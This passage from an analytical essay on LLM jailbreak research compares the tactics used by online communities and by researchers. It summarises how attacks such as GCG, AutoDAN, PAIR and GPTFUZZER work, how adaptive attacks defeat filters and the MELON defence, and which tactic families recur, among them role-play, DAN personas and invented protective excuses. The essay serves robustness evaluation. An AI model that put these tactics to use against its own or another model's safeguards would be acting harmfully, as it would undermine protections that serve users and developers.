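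On the worst-case view, unusual text is a problem only if it makes the attack easy to stop. When Chao and colleagues put a filter that blocks high-perplexity text in front of Vicuna, GCG's success rate fell from 80% to 3%. However, they reused suffixes from the unfiltered model, and an attacker who knew about the filter would have searched for different ones.

Boreiko and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker does know. They set up a threat model, a statement of what an attacker may do, that requires some fluency and records the computation each attack uses. To measure fluency, they counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of text, from sources such as books, web pages, Reddit and computer code. The probability P of a token after the one before it is the number of times the pair occurs, divided by the number of times the first token occurs, with a small correction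 for pairs that never occur. For eight tokens w₁ to w₈, the perplexity is

PPL = (1/P(w₂|w₁) × 1/P(w₃|w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈|w₇))^(1/7).

An attack must keep this below 38,276 in each stretch of eight tokens, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text meets. The number is much larger than the perplexities above because a model that sees only one previous token predicts text far less well. The filter blocked nearly all the original GCG and random-search prompts. Boreiko and colleagues then changed each attack to consider only text that would pass, and ran them on 300 HarmBench requests and ten models:

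| Attack | Average success without the limit | Average success when adapted to it |
|---|---|---|
| Random search with a template | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |

The two attacks the filter had stopped lost only a few points once adapted, and on average they still did better than the attacks designed to be fluent. Researchers therefore can't dismiss numerical search just because its usual output is gibberish. The random search's large lead is weaker evidence for search itself, because some of that lead may come from the handmade template.

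In a smaller test on Llama 2, Boreiko and colleagues replaced their filter with one that used the target model's own perplexity. The adapted random search succeeded just as often, 62% of the time, but needed about four and a half times as much computation. An evaluator who limited the attack's computation could therefore see fewer successes and wrongly conclude that the model was more secure.

The fluency limit is loose, though. It checks only neighbouring pairs, so a text can pass and still make no sense. When the team tightened the limit so that 5% of ordinary text would fail, they struggled to get the random search above a 25% success rate on Llama 2. Even the looser filter rejected 29% of HarmBench's requests in German and 69% in Finnish, so a company with customers in those languages could hardly use it. The experiment shows that attackers can get round a simple fluency check, but not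 that their prompts resemble what users write.

### Adaptive attackers and expert teams

Changing GCG to avoid a filter is a simple example of an adaptive attack, one that the attacker alters after learning how the defence works. *The Attacker Moves Second* tests adaptive attacks against 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these defences, the published attack success rate was near zero, usually measured with a fixed list of old prompts or a standard attack program given little computing power. The paper's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

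One of the 12 defenses, MELON, protects AI agents from instructions hidden in what they read. It runs the model a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the model takes the same actions again, MELON treats them as prompted by the material the model read. A search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without information about this method. With full information, it found attacks that behaved differently in the two runs and succeeded 95% of the time.

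This is a good reason to distrust tests that use only old prompts, whether users or researchers wrote them. It's less helpful for choosing between defences, since nearly all of them failed. According to the paper, its figures aren't necessarily comparable across defences, and filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers. A company that mostly faces such attackers might reasonably install a filter.

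The same paper also makes the case for expert human teams. It argues that although people use automated tools in ordinary computer security, the best new attacks usually depend on human ingenuity. A person can read about a defence, guess where it's weak and abandon an approach that isn't working. The paper's human red-teamers, drawn from an online contest with over 500 participants, broke every defence they faced. It recommends that companies tell their testers exactly which defences are in place, and that academics spend some time trying to break their own defences by hand.

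Human testing is expensive, however, and testers vary in skill. Mazeika and colleagues doubt that manual teams can cover all the situations a model might encounter. Boreiko and colleagues say that people miss many of the unnatural prompts that programs find. These are reasons to use both human testers and programs if the aim is to approximate the strongest attacker.

### Recycled patterns in the newest survey

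*SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, May 2026), a separate paper from the *SoK* that introduced JailbreakDB, surveys many of the attacks published since 2023. It classifies 34 attacks and tests 13 of them on ten models. Xu, Hu and colleagues conclude that most still depend heavily on strategies designed by people, and that these often "recycle fixed patterns", which makes them easier to detect. By their count, 12 of the 34 attacks produce fewer than ten variants of a prompt for a given request, and ten produce more than 100.

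Counting variants may overstate the variety, because a program can write a hundred different prompts that all use the same tactic, such as inventing a professional reason for asking. The survey puts PAIR in the most diverse group, but *WildTeaming at Scale* found only 26 to 30 distinct tactics among PAIR's successful prompts on each model, compared with 39 to 61 for its own method.

The survey also complicates the claim about control. Xu and colleagues had each attack generate ten prompts for each of 12 questions. On nine of the questions, some of PAIR's prompts worked and others failed, so someone who ran PAIR only once on each of two models could easily rank them wrongly. The random search gave mixed results on only one question.

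But the random search seems to go out of date much as public templates do. It succeeded at least 95% of the time on GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen3-235B, but never on o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen2.5-Max. Developers may have trained their models against it, or some of the closed models may have given it less feedback. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

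Xu and colleagues also compare models by their average success rate over the 13 attacks, which doesn't fit the worst-case argument. O1-mini is the most robust by that measure, at 17%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 23% and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 24%. But an attacker who knew which of the 13 worked best on each model would succeed 69% of the time on o1-mini, 80% on Claude and 64% on Gemini, which would make Gemini the most robust.

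## The case that both sources draw on one stock of tactics

A third view is that the source of a jailbreak prompt matters little, because users and researchers draw on the same tactics. On this view, new jailbreaks are mostly new combinations of existing tactics. Someone who asks a publisher's chatbot to play a forgetful librarian and give a novel's ending as a crossword clue may be the first to do so, but role-play and disguised answers are both old tactics. A tester who has covered the individual tactics therefore needn't worry much about whether the next combination comes from Reddit or a research lab.

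Some testers already work this way. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls each tactic a primitive and each combination a composite. Some primitives can carry a harmful request by themselves, while others, such as encodings, only transform the text. A variant is a composite whose details, such as its data format, are settled so that testers can run and score it. The testers took their primitives largely from public sources and left out "dynamic jailbreaks" for now because these are often more complex and expensive. Their collection is therefore a good sample of cheap public techniques, but it omits some powerful attacks.

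This view assumes that the stock of tactics is limited and that users and researchers share it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because researchers could keep reusing one another's tactics while users relied on different ones.

### A dictionary of about 400 skills

The most detailed evidence for a limited stock of tactics comes from *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, by Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026). They hypothesized that new jailbreaks are "largely recombinations of adversarial skills from previous attacks", where a skill is roughly a tactic. They tested this on 32 attack papers published between November 2022 and November 2024.

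An automated pipeline compared harmful requests with their jailbreak versions and listed the skills used to turn one into the other. Published attacks usually started from a plain request, so this comparison is more reliable than the one *WildTeaming at Scale* made with chat logs.

The pipeline found 16,901 skills, many of them nearly identical. For example, PAP and a later attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, both present requests as academic work. Someone using this skill on the publisher's chatbot might claim to be writing a thesis on how novels end.

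Dabas and colleagues then reduced the list with sparse dictionary learning. In its usual form, this method represents each item as a list of numbers, x, and looks for a much smaller set of lists, d₁ to dₖ, that can rebuild every item approximately:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₖdₖ

Here a₁ to aₖ are weights, and most of them should be zero, so that each item needs only a few entries from the dictionary. The program chooses the entries and weights that minimise the total, over all items, of

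‖x − (a₁d₁ + … + aₖdₖ)‖² + λ(|a₁| + … + |aₖ|).

The first part measures how much the rebuilt item differs from the original. The second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The finished dictionary has about 397 entries, or primitives, with readable descriptions written by language models. The *Adversarial Déjà Vu* project website gives the compression as about 35 times, although 16,901 divided by 397 is about 43. The 16,901 figure may include skills from later attacks, which the team kept out of the dictionary for testing.

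Dabas and colleagues built the dictionary from attacks that appeared before 15 August 2024 and tested how well it explained the skills in later attacks. Each of these skills took five to seven primitives to explain, on average. As the team added more attacks to the dictionary, its score for explaining unseen skills rose and then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4. They take this as a sign that new attacks are becoming less novel.

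The website doesn't give the maximum score or identify the judge, so it's hard to know how good 4.3 is. If the maximum is 5, the score may have levelled off partly because it had little room to rise. The earlier rise isn't surprising, because a larger dictionary offers more ways to explain the same skill.

The later attacks in the test also span only about three months, because the papers end in November 2024. Researchers who publish that close together have often read the same work, and some of the later papers were probably under way before the cutoff. Explaining attacks from 2026 with a dictionary from 2024 would be a much harder test.

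A bigger problem is that almost any text can be rebuilt from broad enough parts. Primitives such as "gives a reason for asking" or "requests a particular format" would fit a large share of ordinary messages. Five primitives can also be chosen from 397 in about 80 billion ways, and weighting them adds more possibilities. If later attacks had simply reused old skills, one or two primitives might often have been enough to describe each skill.

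As a control, the team could try using the same dictionary to explain other prompts, such as the instructions teachers give to chatbots. If these scored nearly as well as the later jailbreaks, the dictionary would reflect how people write prompts in general. The website includes no such control.

Unlike the number of prompts in a log, the size of the stock also depends on how similar two tactics must be before researchers merge them. *WildTeaming at Scale* extracted 105,438 tactics from users' prompts and grouped them into 5,688 clusters, about 19 to a cluster. Dabas and colleagues merged theirs about twice as heavily. Researchers who merged the WildTeaming clusters further could report a few hundred tactics from the same data.

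Even a perfect score wouldn't show that users and researchers share tactics, because the attacks before and after the cutoff all came from papers, and a dictionary built from papers would miss any tactics they left out. The mostly expert-written jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* use broad methods that academics would recognise, including ciphers, role-play, prompt injections and adversarial suffixes, and some combine several tactics. That suggests the secrecy around bounties may hide new combinations more than new families, but the sample is small and was chosen by researchers.

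### Automated attacks that start from users' prompts

There is better evidence of sharing in the history of the automated attacks, since several of them start with text that users wrote.

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) takes its name from DAN, a forum prompt. The method starts from a handwritten DAN prompt and has a language model write variations on it, which then go into the genetic search. Liu, Xu and colleagues say it's important that the variations not stray too far from the original, because it has already worked in some settings.

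They also measured how much starting from DAN helps. In a basic version of the search, they replaced DAN with a prompt of similar length that tells the model to act as an assistant that responds to every query. Against Llama 2, the search succeeded on 27% of requests with this replacement and 42% with DAN. When the team sent the same prompts to GPT-3.5, the rates were 30% and 45%. These figures come from a keyword judge, but a language-model judge gave similar ones.

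The DAN prompt alone worked on only 2% of requests against Llama 2, but it was still a useful starting point for the search. However, the prompt that replaced it also tells the model to answer everything, which is a large part of what DAN does. The experiment therefore shows the value of DAN's wording and detail, and probably understates how much its basic tactic contributed to the search.

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapts fuzzing, in which programmers feed altered inputs to software to find bugs. Its program starts with 77 templates that users had shared online. ChatGPT rephrases, shortens, extends or merges them, or writes a new one in the same style, and the program keeps the versions that work.

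Llama 2 did not answer 46 of the team's 100 questions with any of the 77 templates. The team then allowed the program up to 500 queries for each of these questions. Starting from the five best templates, it got answers to all 46, after an average of about 22 queries. When it started from only the 47 templates that had never worked on Llama 2, it still got answers to 21 of the 46.

*GPTFUZZER* explains this by suggesting that the failed templates still contained basic jailbreaking techniques, which rewriting strengthened. That fits the idea of a common stock, but ChatGPT could also have added other tactics while rewriting. The team acknowledges that the new templates often share expressions or structures and that the program has difficulty finding new patterns of attack.

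*WildTeaming at Scale* starts from users' tactics instead of their wording. Its program picks several of the tactics mined from chat logs and has a language model, such as Mixtral or GPT-4, apply them to a plain harmful request. It then discards prompts that are off topic or no longer harmful. The team used this method to build WildJailbreak, a safety-training dataset of 262,000 prompt-response pairs.

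*The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) describes using a language model to extract tactics from WildJailbreak's prompts and apply them to requests from other datasets. By this stage, GPT-4 has described what a user did, a second model has written a prompt from that description, a third has described that prompt, and the new description has gone into more prompts. A tactic may keep its name through all these steps but lose much of what the user wrote.

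People who write prompts by hand also borrow from researchers. *Guarding the Guardrails* classed 51 conversations in its handwritten-prompt challenge as automatic attacks. Participants also relied heavily on role-play, the forums' favourite tactic. It appeared 331 times as part of a combined attack, and in 240 of those cases the model had to pretend to be a different AI. The old DAN template appeared 22 times and still succeeded seven times.

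This evidence doesn't prove that all attacks have a common origin. GCG, for example, doesn't need a jailbreak prompt written by a user to start from. According to *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which turns attack papers into runnable code, researchers often present new attacks as small variants of a prompt or program, but the field has also moved from handmade templates towards more structured mechanisms. The small variants are what we would expect if both sources drew on one stock of tactics. The newer mechanisms may or may not fit that view, and AutoDAN's origins don't settle the question.

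### What experts and novices wrote

People might also arrive at the same tactics without copying each other, because the same ideas occur to anyone who wants to get round a refusal. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for this in *Don't Listen To Me* by watching people write jailbreaks.

They first collected 448 prompts from forums, chat servers and websites, and sorted them into ten patterns within five categories. Two coders agreed closely on the sorting, with a kappa of 0.873. About 80% of the prompts asked the model to play a role or simulate another AI.

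The team then recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth. Half were novices, who rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at five or less out of ten, and half were "experts", who rated it at six or more. Each had to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story, with unlimited attempts. To avoid influencing them, the team showed them no sample jailbreaks beforehand. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts.

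Yu and colleagues report that 41 of the 46 experts imitated existing jailbreak prompts to some degree, often reusing stock phrases or the names of well-known personas such as DAN. (The paper gives this as 95.3%, but 41 out of 46 is 89%.) The experts also tended to get more detailed answers and succeed more often.

Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the fake story, compared with 11 of the experts, and 21 went on to make small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions. None of these attempts worked. But novices also came up with disguised intentions, role-play and simulated AIs, apparently without copying them. Yu and colleagues found the novices' prompts more varied than the experts'.

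One of 92 participants had ChatGPT draft a prompt, sent it to the target, and fed the reply back so that ChatGPT could revise its approach. PAIR, an attack made by researchers, automates much the same loop. If a participant can arrive at a researchers' method, online communities and researchers may use some of the same tactics even where neither has read the other's work.

The novices also used a pattern that wasn't among the ten. In this pattern, which the team named "Protective Imperative", the writer claims that an answer will keep somebody safe. A reader might tell the publisher's chatbot that a nervous friend is about to start the novel and that she needs to know whether the ending will upset him. Everyone who used this pattern got at least one detailed answer.

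Whether this counts as a new tactic depends on how broadly one defines a tactic. Yu and colleagues treat it as a new pattern within an old category, disguised intent, which already included claims to be doing research or telling a joke. A supporter of the shared-stock view could reasonably say that the novices had found another excuse. But a model trained to refuse supposed researchers may still help someone who says a friend is in danger. Testers can usefully treat the category as a single tactic only if models that resist one excuse also resist the others.

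The study is stronger evidence that beginners can find working tactics than that they find them independently. Every participant had used ChatGPT before, and jailbreaking had been in the news since early 2023, so some may have half-remembered the tactics they seemed to reinvent. The experts rated themselves, and relatively few chose eight or higher, so they probably resembled keen hobbyists more than people who win bounties. All participants also worked on the same request, for a fake news story. That request lends itself to excuses and fiction, and a request for working malware might have led people to different tactics.

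ChatGPT's help made no statistically significant difference to the best answer participants obtained (p = 0.116). With 46 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### Hackers' conversations and everyone else's

Similar writing would be another sign of a common stock, since specialists with their own tactics might have conversations that look more complicated than the general public's. Creo and colleagues found little difference in complexity between groups of users, or between jailbreaks and ordinary chats.

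The study's conversations came from six datasets of very different sizes. To stop the largest from dominating, the study sampled up to 10,000 successful jailbreaks, 10,000 failed ones and 10,000 ordinary chats from each dataset, which left 103,981 conversations to analyse.

They measured differences with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak scores higher on some measure than a randomly chosen ordinary chat, minus the probability that it scores lower. The 0.20 for length in words means that, ignoring ties, the jailbreak would be longer 60% of the time and shorter 40% of the time.

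Creo and colleagues treat differences smaller than 0.15 in either direction as negligible. Across twelve measures and three kinds of conversation, 33 of their 36 comparisons fell below that limit. The three exceptions all involved successful jailbreaks, which were a little longer than ordinary chats, had less varied vocabulary (−0.18) and were more repetitive (−0.16). Longer texts tend to repeat words, so these three differences may be largely the same one.

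The average difference of 0.016 understates how much the groups differ, because positive and negative differences cancel out. The count of 33 out of 36 avoids this problem and still suggests that the differences are small.

Creo and colleagues compared the datasets with one another and found that 94% of the differences were negligible or small. The largest were between the two DEF CON red-teaming events, held in consecutive years, at −0.45 for length and 0.39 for repetitiveness. Specialist and general datasets mostly differed less than these two did. They conclude that people write with similar complexity whichever community they belong to.

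But the DEF CON data contains few jailbreaks. The researchers read a sample from the two events and from ShareGPT, a site where people shared their chats, and found that most conversations weren't jailbreak attempts. Many were general knowledge questions or tests of what the system could do. The comparison is therefore largely between hackers' ordinary conversations and other people's, which are likely to be similar anyway.

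The study's toxicity-based labels also miss many people who disguised their requests well, and a specialist's skill would be most likely to show in careful disguise.

Even with better labels, measuring the complexity of prompts would be a poor substitute for comparing their tactics. A prompt that casts the publisher's chatbot as a librarian and one that claims to come from a thesis student could have the same length, vocabulary and reading level. They would score similarly on all twelve measures, although a model might comply with one and refuse the other.

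The data also contains no collection of automated attacks or prompts from company bounties, so the study mainly compares some users with others. Creo and colleagues themselves suggest that academic research may be the only source of truly novel, highly complex jailbreaks. They worry that once researchers publish such an attack, ordinary users who would never have invented it could copy it.

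## How to tell whether a tactic is missing from a source

If users and researchers use the same tactics, a large enough sample of either group's prompts should contain nearly all the tactics in the other's. Checking this means labelling the tactics in both samples and looking for any that occur in only one. However, a tactic that a group uses can be missing from its labelled sample because the sample was small, a filter removed the prompts that used it, or the labeller gave it another name.

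Suppose a researcher reads 400 prompts that a program wrote to attack the publisher's chatbot, and none of them asks for the novel's ending as a crossword clue. She can safely say that the dataset has no crossword prompts. She can say that the program rarely writes them only if she knows that the 400 prompts fairly represent its output, and how rare a tactic must be before a sample that size would probably miss it. She could say that researchers never use crosswords only if she knew about every other program and every professional red-teamer, including those whose work is secret, because a single counterexample would prove her wrong.

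A tactic missing from a dataset may still be used by the group the dataset samples. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that people mistake types they haven't seen for types that don't exist. One of its examples is a statistical analysis of Shakespeare's works, which suggested that he knew at least 35,000 words that don't appear in them.

### The chance of missing a rare tactic

If a tactic occurs in a share p of a source's prompts, and a sample contains n prompts drawn independently, the chance that the sample misses the tactic altogether is

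(1 − p)^n.

A tactic that occurs in one prompt in a thousand has a 67% chance of being absent from a sample of 400 prompts, and about a 0.01% chance of being absent from a sample of 8,981. *WildTeaming at Scale* analysed 400 prompts from PAIR, the attack in which a language model keeps revising its own prompt, and 8,981 from the WildChat log. So even if PAIR and WildChat's users both used a hundred such tactics at the same rate, about 67 of them would seem to be used only by WildChat's users.

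By the same formula, a researcher who finds no crossword in 400 prompts can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.75%. With 8,981 prompts, the limit would be 0.03%. Collections of expert prompts are often much smaller. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* used 28 jailbreaks, and a random sample of that size has a 24% chance of missing a tactic that appears in 5% of expert prompts.

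These figures assume independent prompts, but many prompts are copies or variants of one another. *AI Security Leaderboard* corrects for this by calculating an effective sample size. It measures the similarity ρ of two jailbreaks as the number of tactics they share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring any tactic common to the whole collection. If all n jailbreaks have equal weight and every pair is equally similar, the effective sample size is

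n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With a similarity of just 0.01, 400 prompts count as about 80 independent ones. This raises the chance of missing a tactic found in one in a thousand prompts from 67% to 92%. The leaderboard's correction was meant for a different use, so 92% is only a rough guide.

A sample also contains some evidence about what it lacks. If many of its tactics occur only once, there are probably others that it missed. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard tool in ecology and linguistics, takes the share of items whose type has occurred exactly once as the chance that the next item will be of a new type. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee of its accuracy: with N independent items, the estimate is within

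1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N)

of the truth with probability at least 1 − γ. For γ = 5%, the margin is about 12 percentage points with 1,854 items, the number of times GPT-4 identified a tactic in PAIR's prompts. With WildChat's 62,218 it's about two points. The real margins are wider, because tactics in the same prompt aren't independent.

A team that collects prompts until new tactics stop appearing can stop too early, because it checks its estimate of what is missing repeatedly and the estimate may be low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the probability of unseen AI failures, which remains valid however often the tester checks it. The same reasoning could apply to unseen tactics.

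Li and colleagues also let the tester choose what counts as unseen. One option is to treat a failure as new only if the developer's existing fixes wouldn't cover it. For jailbreaks, this would be a practical way to decide whether claiming to protect a nervous friend is a new tactic or a version of a known one.

A tactic can also be present but too rare to test properly. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing approach to categories that have fewer examples than a chosen minimum. A tester who wants at least ten examples of every tactic could use it to estimate how much of the traffic uses tactics with fewer than ten.

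### Comparing WildTeaming's counts

*WildTeaming at Scale* counted clusters of tactics in chat logs and several other sources. The table below gives the main counts, and its last column is calculated from them. A mention is one tactic that GPT-4 identified in one prompt.

| Source | Prompts | Tactic mentions | Clusters | Clusters per 100 mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 7,873 | 43,220 | 2,526 | 5.8 |
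| WildChat | 8,981 | 62,218 | 3,903 | 6.3 |
| Both logs | 16,854 | 105,438 | 5,688 | 5.4 |
| DAN templates | 666 | 4,378 | 510 | 11.6 |
| TrustLLM templates | 1,400 | 4,531 | 280 | 6.2 |
| PAIR | 400 | 1,854 | 162 | 8.7 |
| TAP | 398 | 1,861 | 149 | 8.0 |
| PAP | 398 | 1,564 | 118 | 7.5 |

The DAN templates are community-shared prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection, and TrustLLM is a benchmark of models' trustworthiness.

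The paper concludes that users' logged prompts contain the richest set of tactics. WildChat has 24 times as many clusters as PAIR, but it also has 22 times as many prompts and 34 times as many mentions. PAIR has more clusters per hundred mentions, 8.7 compared with 6.3 for WildChat.

That comparison isn't fair either, because the ratio falls as a sample grows. If a source had 100 equally common tactics, a hundred mentions would include about 63 of them, and a thousand would include practically all. The ratio would drop from 63 per hundred mentions to 10, although the source hadn't changed. The ratio for the two chat logs combined is likewise lower than for either log alone.

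Ecologists deal with this problem through rarefaction, which cuts the larger sample down to the size of the smaller one. They draw m items at random, count the types, repeat this many times and take the average. There is also an exact formula. If a sample has N items, of which Nᵢ are of type i, the expected number of types among m of them is

E(m) = Σᵢ [1 − C(N − Nᵢ, m) / C(N, m)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that the draw misses type i. When m is small compared with N, it's close to (1 − p)^m, with p = Nᵢ/N.

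The formula requires the number of mentions of each tactic, but the published table has only totals. These still set a minimum. Each further mention is less likely than the last to add a new tactic cluster, so a random third of the mentions contains, on average, at least a third of the clusters. A random sample of 1,854 mentions from the DAN templates, matching PAIR's total, would contain at least 216 clusters on average, compared with PAIR's 162. On GPT-4's labels, these community-shared prompts were therefore more varied than PAIR's. WildChat's minimum is 116, so its prompts could be more or less varied than PAIR's.

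WildChat does better if both samples have the same number of prompts. Random samples of 400 WildChat prompts would average at least 174 clusters. But its prompts contain an average of 6.9 tactics, compared with 4.6 for PAIR, so 400 of them make a larger sample of tactics. *Separating Sampling Bias From Abundance*, which compares ways of catching wild bees, similarly equalised the number of bees because one sample didn't involve the same effort under every method.

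Counting mentions of tactics is the closest equivalent for jailbreaks. But the tactics in a prompt come as a set, so drawing them one at a time can exaggerate the variety in a small sample. A careful study would draw whole prompts and plot the variety of tactics against both the number of prompts and the number of mentions.

Even a proper rarefaction, which compares how many tactics appear in equal-sized samples, wouldn't show that users are more inventive than researchers. PAIR is one program following one set of instructions, while hundreds of people wrote the community-shared prompts.

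### Two groups of users with few tactics in common

LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat are a useful check because both contain users' prompts, which the same team filtered and labelled in the same way. LMSYS-Chat-1M has 2,526 clusters and WildChat has 3,903, which adds up to 6,429, but the combined figure is 5,688. If that is the number of clusters found in at least one log, the two logs share only 741, and the other 4,947 (87% of the 5,688) appear in a single log.

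Small samples of rare tactics and inconsistent labels could each account for much of the gap between the two sets of users. The users also differ somewhat in who they are and which models they were using, but it would be odd to conclude that they have separate traditions of jailbreaking. If a comparison of users with researchers also found 87% of tactics on one side only, it would look no different from this comparison of users with users.

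The figure of 741 depends on how the team clustered the data. The paper gives the embedding model and the similarity threshold, but not whether the team clustered the sources together or separately. Subtracting the totals gives the right overlap if the team clustered everything once, but could mislead if it clustered each log and then clustered the combined data from scratch. For example, one new cluster might combine a cluster from LMSYS-Chat-1M with two from WildChat. The total would fall by two, but the logs would share only one cluster.

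### How filters and labels create differences

The chat-log filter could remove encoded requests at either of its two steps. The moderation tool might not detect the hidden content, and Tulu2-7B, the small model that had to give a harmful reply, might not be able to decode the request. If ciphers were missing from the resulting list of tactics, the reason could be that Tulu2-7B couldn't decode them rather than that users rarely tried them.

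The 35 seed tactics given to GPT-4, which came from users' prompts, may also have introduced bias. GPT-4 could reuse the same name and definition whenever it found a listed tactic, but it might define an unlisted one slightly differently each time, and some of those definitions could end up in separate clusters. A source with many unlisted tactics could therefore seem more varied than it was.

GPT-4 also identified tactics in fairly plain prompts. It found an average of 1.8 to 2.1 per prompt in samples from three safety-training datasets, which the paper criticises for containing too few adversarial examples. Some of these may be real tactics, but the starting list of tactics includes a polite tone. If WildChat's users write "please" and an attack program's prompts don't include it, politeness will look like a tactic that only users know.

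The paper's results for AutoDAN, the genetic search that starts from a DAN prompt, raise more doubts about the labels. AutoDAN's successful prompts were nearly identical in meaning, with an average similarity of at least 0.95, compared with about 0.53 for PAIR. Yet on the same four models, the team counted more clusters of tactics for AutoDAN (36 to 40) than for PAIR (27 to 30). A DAN prompt combines many tactics, but GPT-4 may also have described the same passages in different ways. This count for PAIR is far below the 162 in the table, partly because it covers only successful attacks on 159 requests.

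The similarity threshold for merging definitions, 0.75, matters just as much. One of the paper's example clusters combines asking for harmful content "without any subtlety" with asking for it in disguise. Another combines playing a character who breaks rules with threatening the model's existence. But the starting list counts writing a request in JSON and writing it in CSV, two common data formats, as separate tactics.

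The threshold therefore affects how much the sources appear to overlap, as well as the number of distinct tactics. Raising it from very low to very high would take the sources from all appearing to share the same few tactics to appearing to share almost none.

The number of labels per prompt also affects whether a tactic appears to be missing. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) used the same 35 tactics, but had GPT-4o choose only the dominant one in each prompt. It calculated an effective number of tactics, 2^H, where H is the entropy of the labels, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Its attacker scored 4.6 and a comparison attacker 1.9. This score is a reasonable way to detect a program that keeps repeating itself but a poor way to find missing tactics, because a rare tactic barely changes the entropy and may never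 be dominant in any prompt.

Differences between requests can also look like differences between tactics. To test this in *COFIBREAK*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model combine 50 harmful requests with various tactics, then measured how similar the resulting prompts' embeddings were. In one test, two prompts with the same request and tactic had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing the tactic lowered it only to 0.65, but changing the request lowered it to 0.35.

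*WildTeaming at Scale* partly avoids this problem by embedding definitions of tactics instead of whole prompts. But some of its definitions mention the subject of the request, such as playing a sexual character or using euphemisms for explicit material. Most flagged WildChat messages are sexual, so these definitions could appear to describe users' tactics when they describe role-play and euphemism applied to what users wanted.

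### CoFiBreak's count of successful strategies

Song and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison, but only between automated attacks. They trained a language model, CoFiBreak, to write attacks that unfold over several messages. They rewarded it for attacks that worked, and gave it an extra reward if those attacks also differed from its other attempts.

The researchers compared CoFiBreak with five other attackers on the same 159 HarmBench requests, with ten attempts at each. They labeled the messages using the 397 skills from *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, a list independent of the seven broad strategies used in CoFiBreak's training. A program selected the 20 skills closest in meaning to each message, and GPT-4o-mini decided which of them applied, supporting every label with an exact quotation of at least 15 characters. Each skill counted once per successful conversation, however many messages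 used it.

For the rarefaction, Song and colleagues put each program's successful attacks in random order 80 times and averaged the number of different skills found as the attacks accumulated. They compared CoFiBreak with SEMA, the strongest of the other attackers on this measure, over the same number of successes as SEMA achieved. CoFiBreak used 1.9 times as many different skills as SEMA against GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many against Claude Opus 4.6, and twice as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

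The requests, labels and number of successes match, so a difference in sample size can't explain the gap. But the matched samples may be small. SEMA's success rate per attempt on GPT-5-mini was 5.7%, which suggests about 90 successes in 1,590 attempts.

The list also has a version of the polite-tone problem. It includes asking where to buy illegal goods, which is a kind of request, and openly asking for help with something illegal, which people do when they aren't using a tactic. Song and colleagues didn't merge overlapping skills, so a program could raise its count by using several versions of the same idea.

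Their method would need changes before anyone used it to compare users with researchers. It counts only successful attacks, which is sensible for finding a model's weaknesses but leaves out any tactic that a group uses without success. Its list of skills comes from research papers, so a tactic that only users knew would get the label of the nearest published skill or no label.

### A matched comparison of users and researchers

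A fair comparison would need prompts from the same period that target similar models and ask for similar things. Otherwise, a change in the models or a difference in subject could look like a difference in tactics. Both groups' prompts would have to go through the same filters, and those filters would have to keep failed prompts. The researchers' prompts should come from many programs and expert teams, since 400 more prompts from PAIR would reveal little about other researchers' methods.

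It's less obvious how many prompts to take from each person or program. *The Attacker Moves Second* notes that people in open contests range from experts to beginners, and that some submit large numbers of useless attempts, possibly with scripts. Programs can make thousands of times as many attempts as a person. Equal numbers of prompts therefore don't represent equal effort or skill. Removing near-copies and limiting the number of prompts from each author would at least prevent a few prolific sources from dominating the sample.

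The list of tactics should come from both the online communities and the researchers, and the labellers shouldn't know which group wrote a prompt. They should label some ordinary messages too, to show which supposed tactics are just normal ways of writing. The team could then cluster all the labels together and repeat the analysis at several thresholds.

Even after the team cuts both samples to the same size, some tactics could appear in only one of them by chance. To estimate how many, the team could shuffle the "user" and "researcher" labels among authors many times and count the one-sided tactics after each shuffle. If the groups really differ, the original data should contain clearly more one-sided tactics than the shuffled data. For any tactic found in only one group, the team could report the highest rate at which the other group might still be using it. If the other group's sample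 had 3,000 independent prompts and no examples, that rate would be about one prompt in a thousand.

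## Which tactic families appear in only one source

Confirming that only online communities or only researchers use a tactic would require a large, representative comparison of their prompts, but even a small or unrepresentative study can disprove such a claim by finding a counterexample.

*Summon a Demon and Bind it*, a useful source here, draws on interviews from December 2022 and January 2023 with people active in online discussions of jailbreaking. The researchers also asked them to demonstrate their methods, then sorted the results into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. They mostly didn't count how many people used each one, because they wanted to record the range of methods, including any used by only one person.

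*JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for searching chat logs for jailbreaks that users had not shared with others. The tool plots similar conversations close together, marks conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged a reply, and compares each message with 666 community-shared prompts. An analyst can pick a cluster with many flagged replies and read its conversations in full.

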